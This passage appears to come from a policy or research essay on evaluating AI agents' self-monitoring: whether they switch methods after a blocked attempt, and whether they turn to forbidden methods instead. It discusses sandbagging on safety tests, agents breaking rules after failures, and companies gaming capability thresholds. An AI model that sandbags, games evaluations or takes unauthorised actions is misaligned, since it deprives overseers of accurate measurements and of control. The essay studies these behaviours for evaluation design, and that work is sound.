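The most ambitious use of such a test would be to set a threshold for self-monitoring above which a model would need extra safeguards. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats a skill as dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. Failed attempts are one such constraint, and an agent that could predict its failures would weaken that constraint for theft, hacking and many other harms at once. OpenAI's Research Categories already allow for abilities that cause no direct harm but could undermine safeguards.

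A threshold makes sense only if a higher score means more danger, but better self-monitoring also prevents accidents. A company could stay below the threshold by training its models to misjudge themselves, which would make them less likely to stop when they should. Self-monitoring would also have trouble meeting OpenAI's five criteria for Tracked Categories, because one of them requires evaluations that closely track the potential for severe harm, and nobody has shown that self-monitoring scores do. Stix and colleagues focus on where people deploy an AI system, what it can affect and what it has permission to do, because they consider the role of capabilities and propensities in loss of control too poorly understood.

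A more modest use would be to correct how people read other results. OpenAI's framework offers a precedent in how it handles sandbagging, in which a model performs differently in a safety test than it would in real conditions. OpenAI can either find an elicitation method that overcomes the problem or use a conservative upper bound on what the model could do. Testers could treat a failure to switch methods the same way. They would report that Agent X solved 30 blocked tasks but might solve up to 80 if someone pointed it to the right method.

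The correction could also lower a score. Upreti and colleagues use the term "capability overstatement" for an agent that passes a benchmark overall but does badly on a component that the benchmark seems to require. Agent Y's 50 successes on blocked tasks overstate its ability to recover by permitted methods, for which the count is closer to 26. But successes by forbidden methods still matter in a test for danger, because a real attacker would not care whether the agent followed the rules.

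The main objection to an upward correction is that the hint may supply the hardest part of the task. If most people who want to cause some harm fail because they don't know which method to use, a score obtained with the hint will exaggerate the danger. The CSIS guide recommends specifying who would use the model and what they already have. An expert could probably give Agent X the hint, so 80 might be a fair estimate of what X could do for an expert. For a novice working alone, the score without the hint, or with whatever scaffold the novice could easily obtain, would be more informative.

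Testers could also report self-monitoring and strategy selection as components of existing autonomy tests, without setting thresholds for them. End-to-end tests already include these abilities, since an agent that can't recover from a failed method will fail tasks that require it to. Reporting them separately therefore adds nothing for someone who only wants to know whether an agent can complete a particular set of tasks with a particular scaffold.

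But the total depends on how often the tasks block the obvious method. X and Y tie only because half of the tasks block it. If 10% did, X would score 84% and Y 68%. If 80% did, X would score 42% and Y 54%. An end-to-end test therefore gives strategy selection a weight that its designers may never have chosen, and the weight in real work could be quite different. With separate scores for open and blocked tasks, anyone could recalculate the total for the mix they expect.

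Separate scores could also affect which models receive a full assessment. Under the EU Code, a company can omit parts of the assessment for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on benchmarks of general and risk-specific capabilities and have no known difference that would materially increase the risk. Suppose X is already on the market, the same company wants to release Y, and their total scores are equal. Without the component results, the company might not know that Y breaks the rules far more often when its first method fails.

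Reporting components is the easiest of the three uses to defend for now, because it doesn't assume that better self-monitoring is dangerous or that an expert user could overcome a weakness seen in testing. Companies could include the results in the kind of safety documentation that OpenAI proposes, and reconsider a threshold if the scores predicted harm.

### Testing whether it improves forecasts

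Forecasters can already extrapolate time horizons, so measuring self-monitoring is worthwhile only if it improves on predictions made from time horizons alone.

The forecaster first needs an outcome to predict. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose a 0-to-5 warning scale for loss of control, on which Level 1 is behaviour that appears only in research, Level 2 is isolated incidents in real use, and Level 3 is consistent patterns across deployments. The scale is probably too coarse to compare individual models. A better target would be the number of unauthorised actions per million runs in a company's own use, provided the company looked for them equally carefully with every model.

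The forecaster would also need the same measurements for several generations of models. Before each new model went into use, the forecaster would make two sets of forecasts, one using only time horizons and the other adding a measure such as the share of noticed failures after which an agent turned to a forbidden method. The forecaster would compare the errors of the two sets afterwards. If the added measure repeatedly reduced the errors, it would be providing information that time horizons did not.

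Looking back at old data gives much weaker evidence, because there are few models and many things to measure. Six measures made of random numbers would, on average, appear to explain about 55% of the variation among 12 models. A single random measure would appear to explain about 9%. The forecaster should therefore choose one or two measures in advance. Models from the same company also tend to share training methods, so 12 models from three companies provide less independent evidence than 12 unrelated models would.

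If testers keep the same tasks for years, new models will eventually solve nearly all of them, and the scores will stop separating good strategy selection from bad. Testers could make the tasks harder each time, but then a change in the score may come from the tasks rather than the models. A reasonable compromise is to keep some old tasks in every round and add new ones that the latest models usually solve in the open version but often fail in the blocked version.

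The difference between an agent's results with and without the hint may help forecast capability as well as risk. For example, agent X might solve 50 more blocked tasks with the hint, and agent Y only 5 more. If a large difference means that a model has skills it isn't using, better scaffolds should extend X's time horizon more than Y's. Whenever a widely used scaffold improves, testers could check this by running the same models in the new version.
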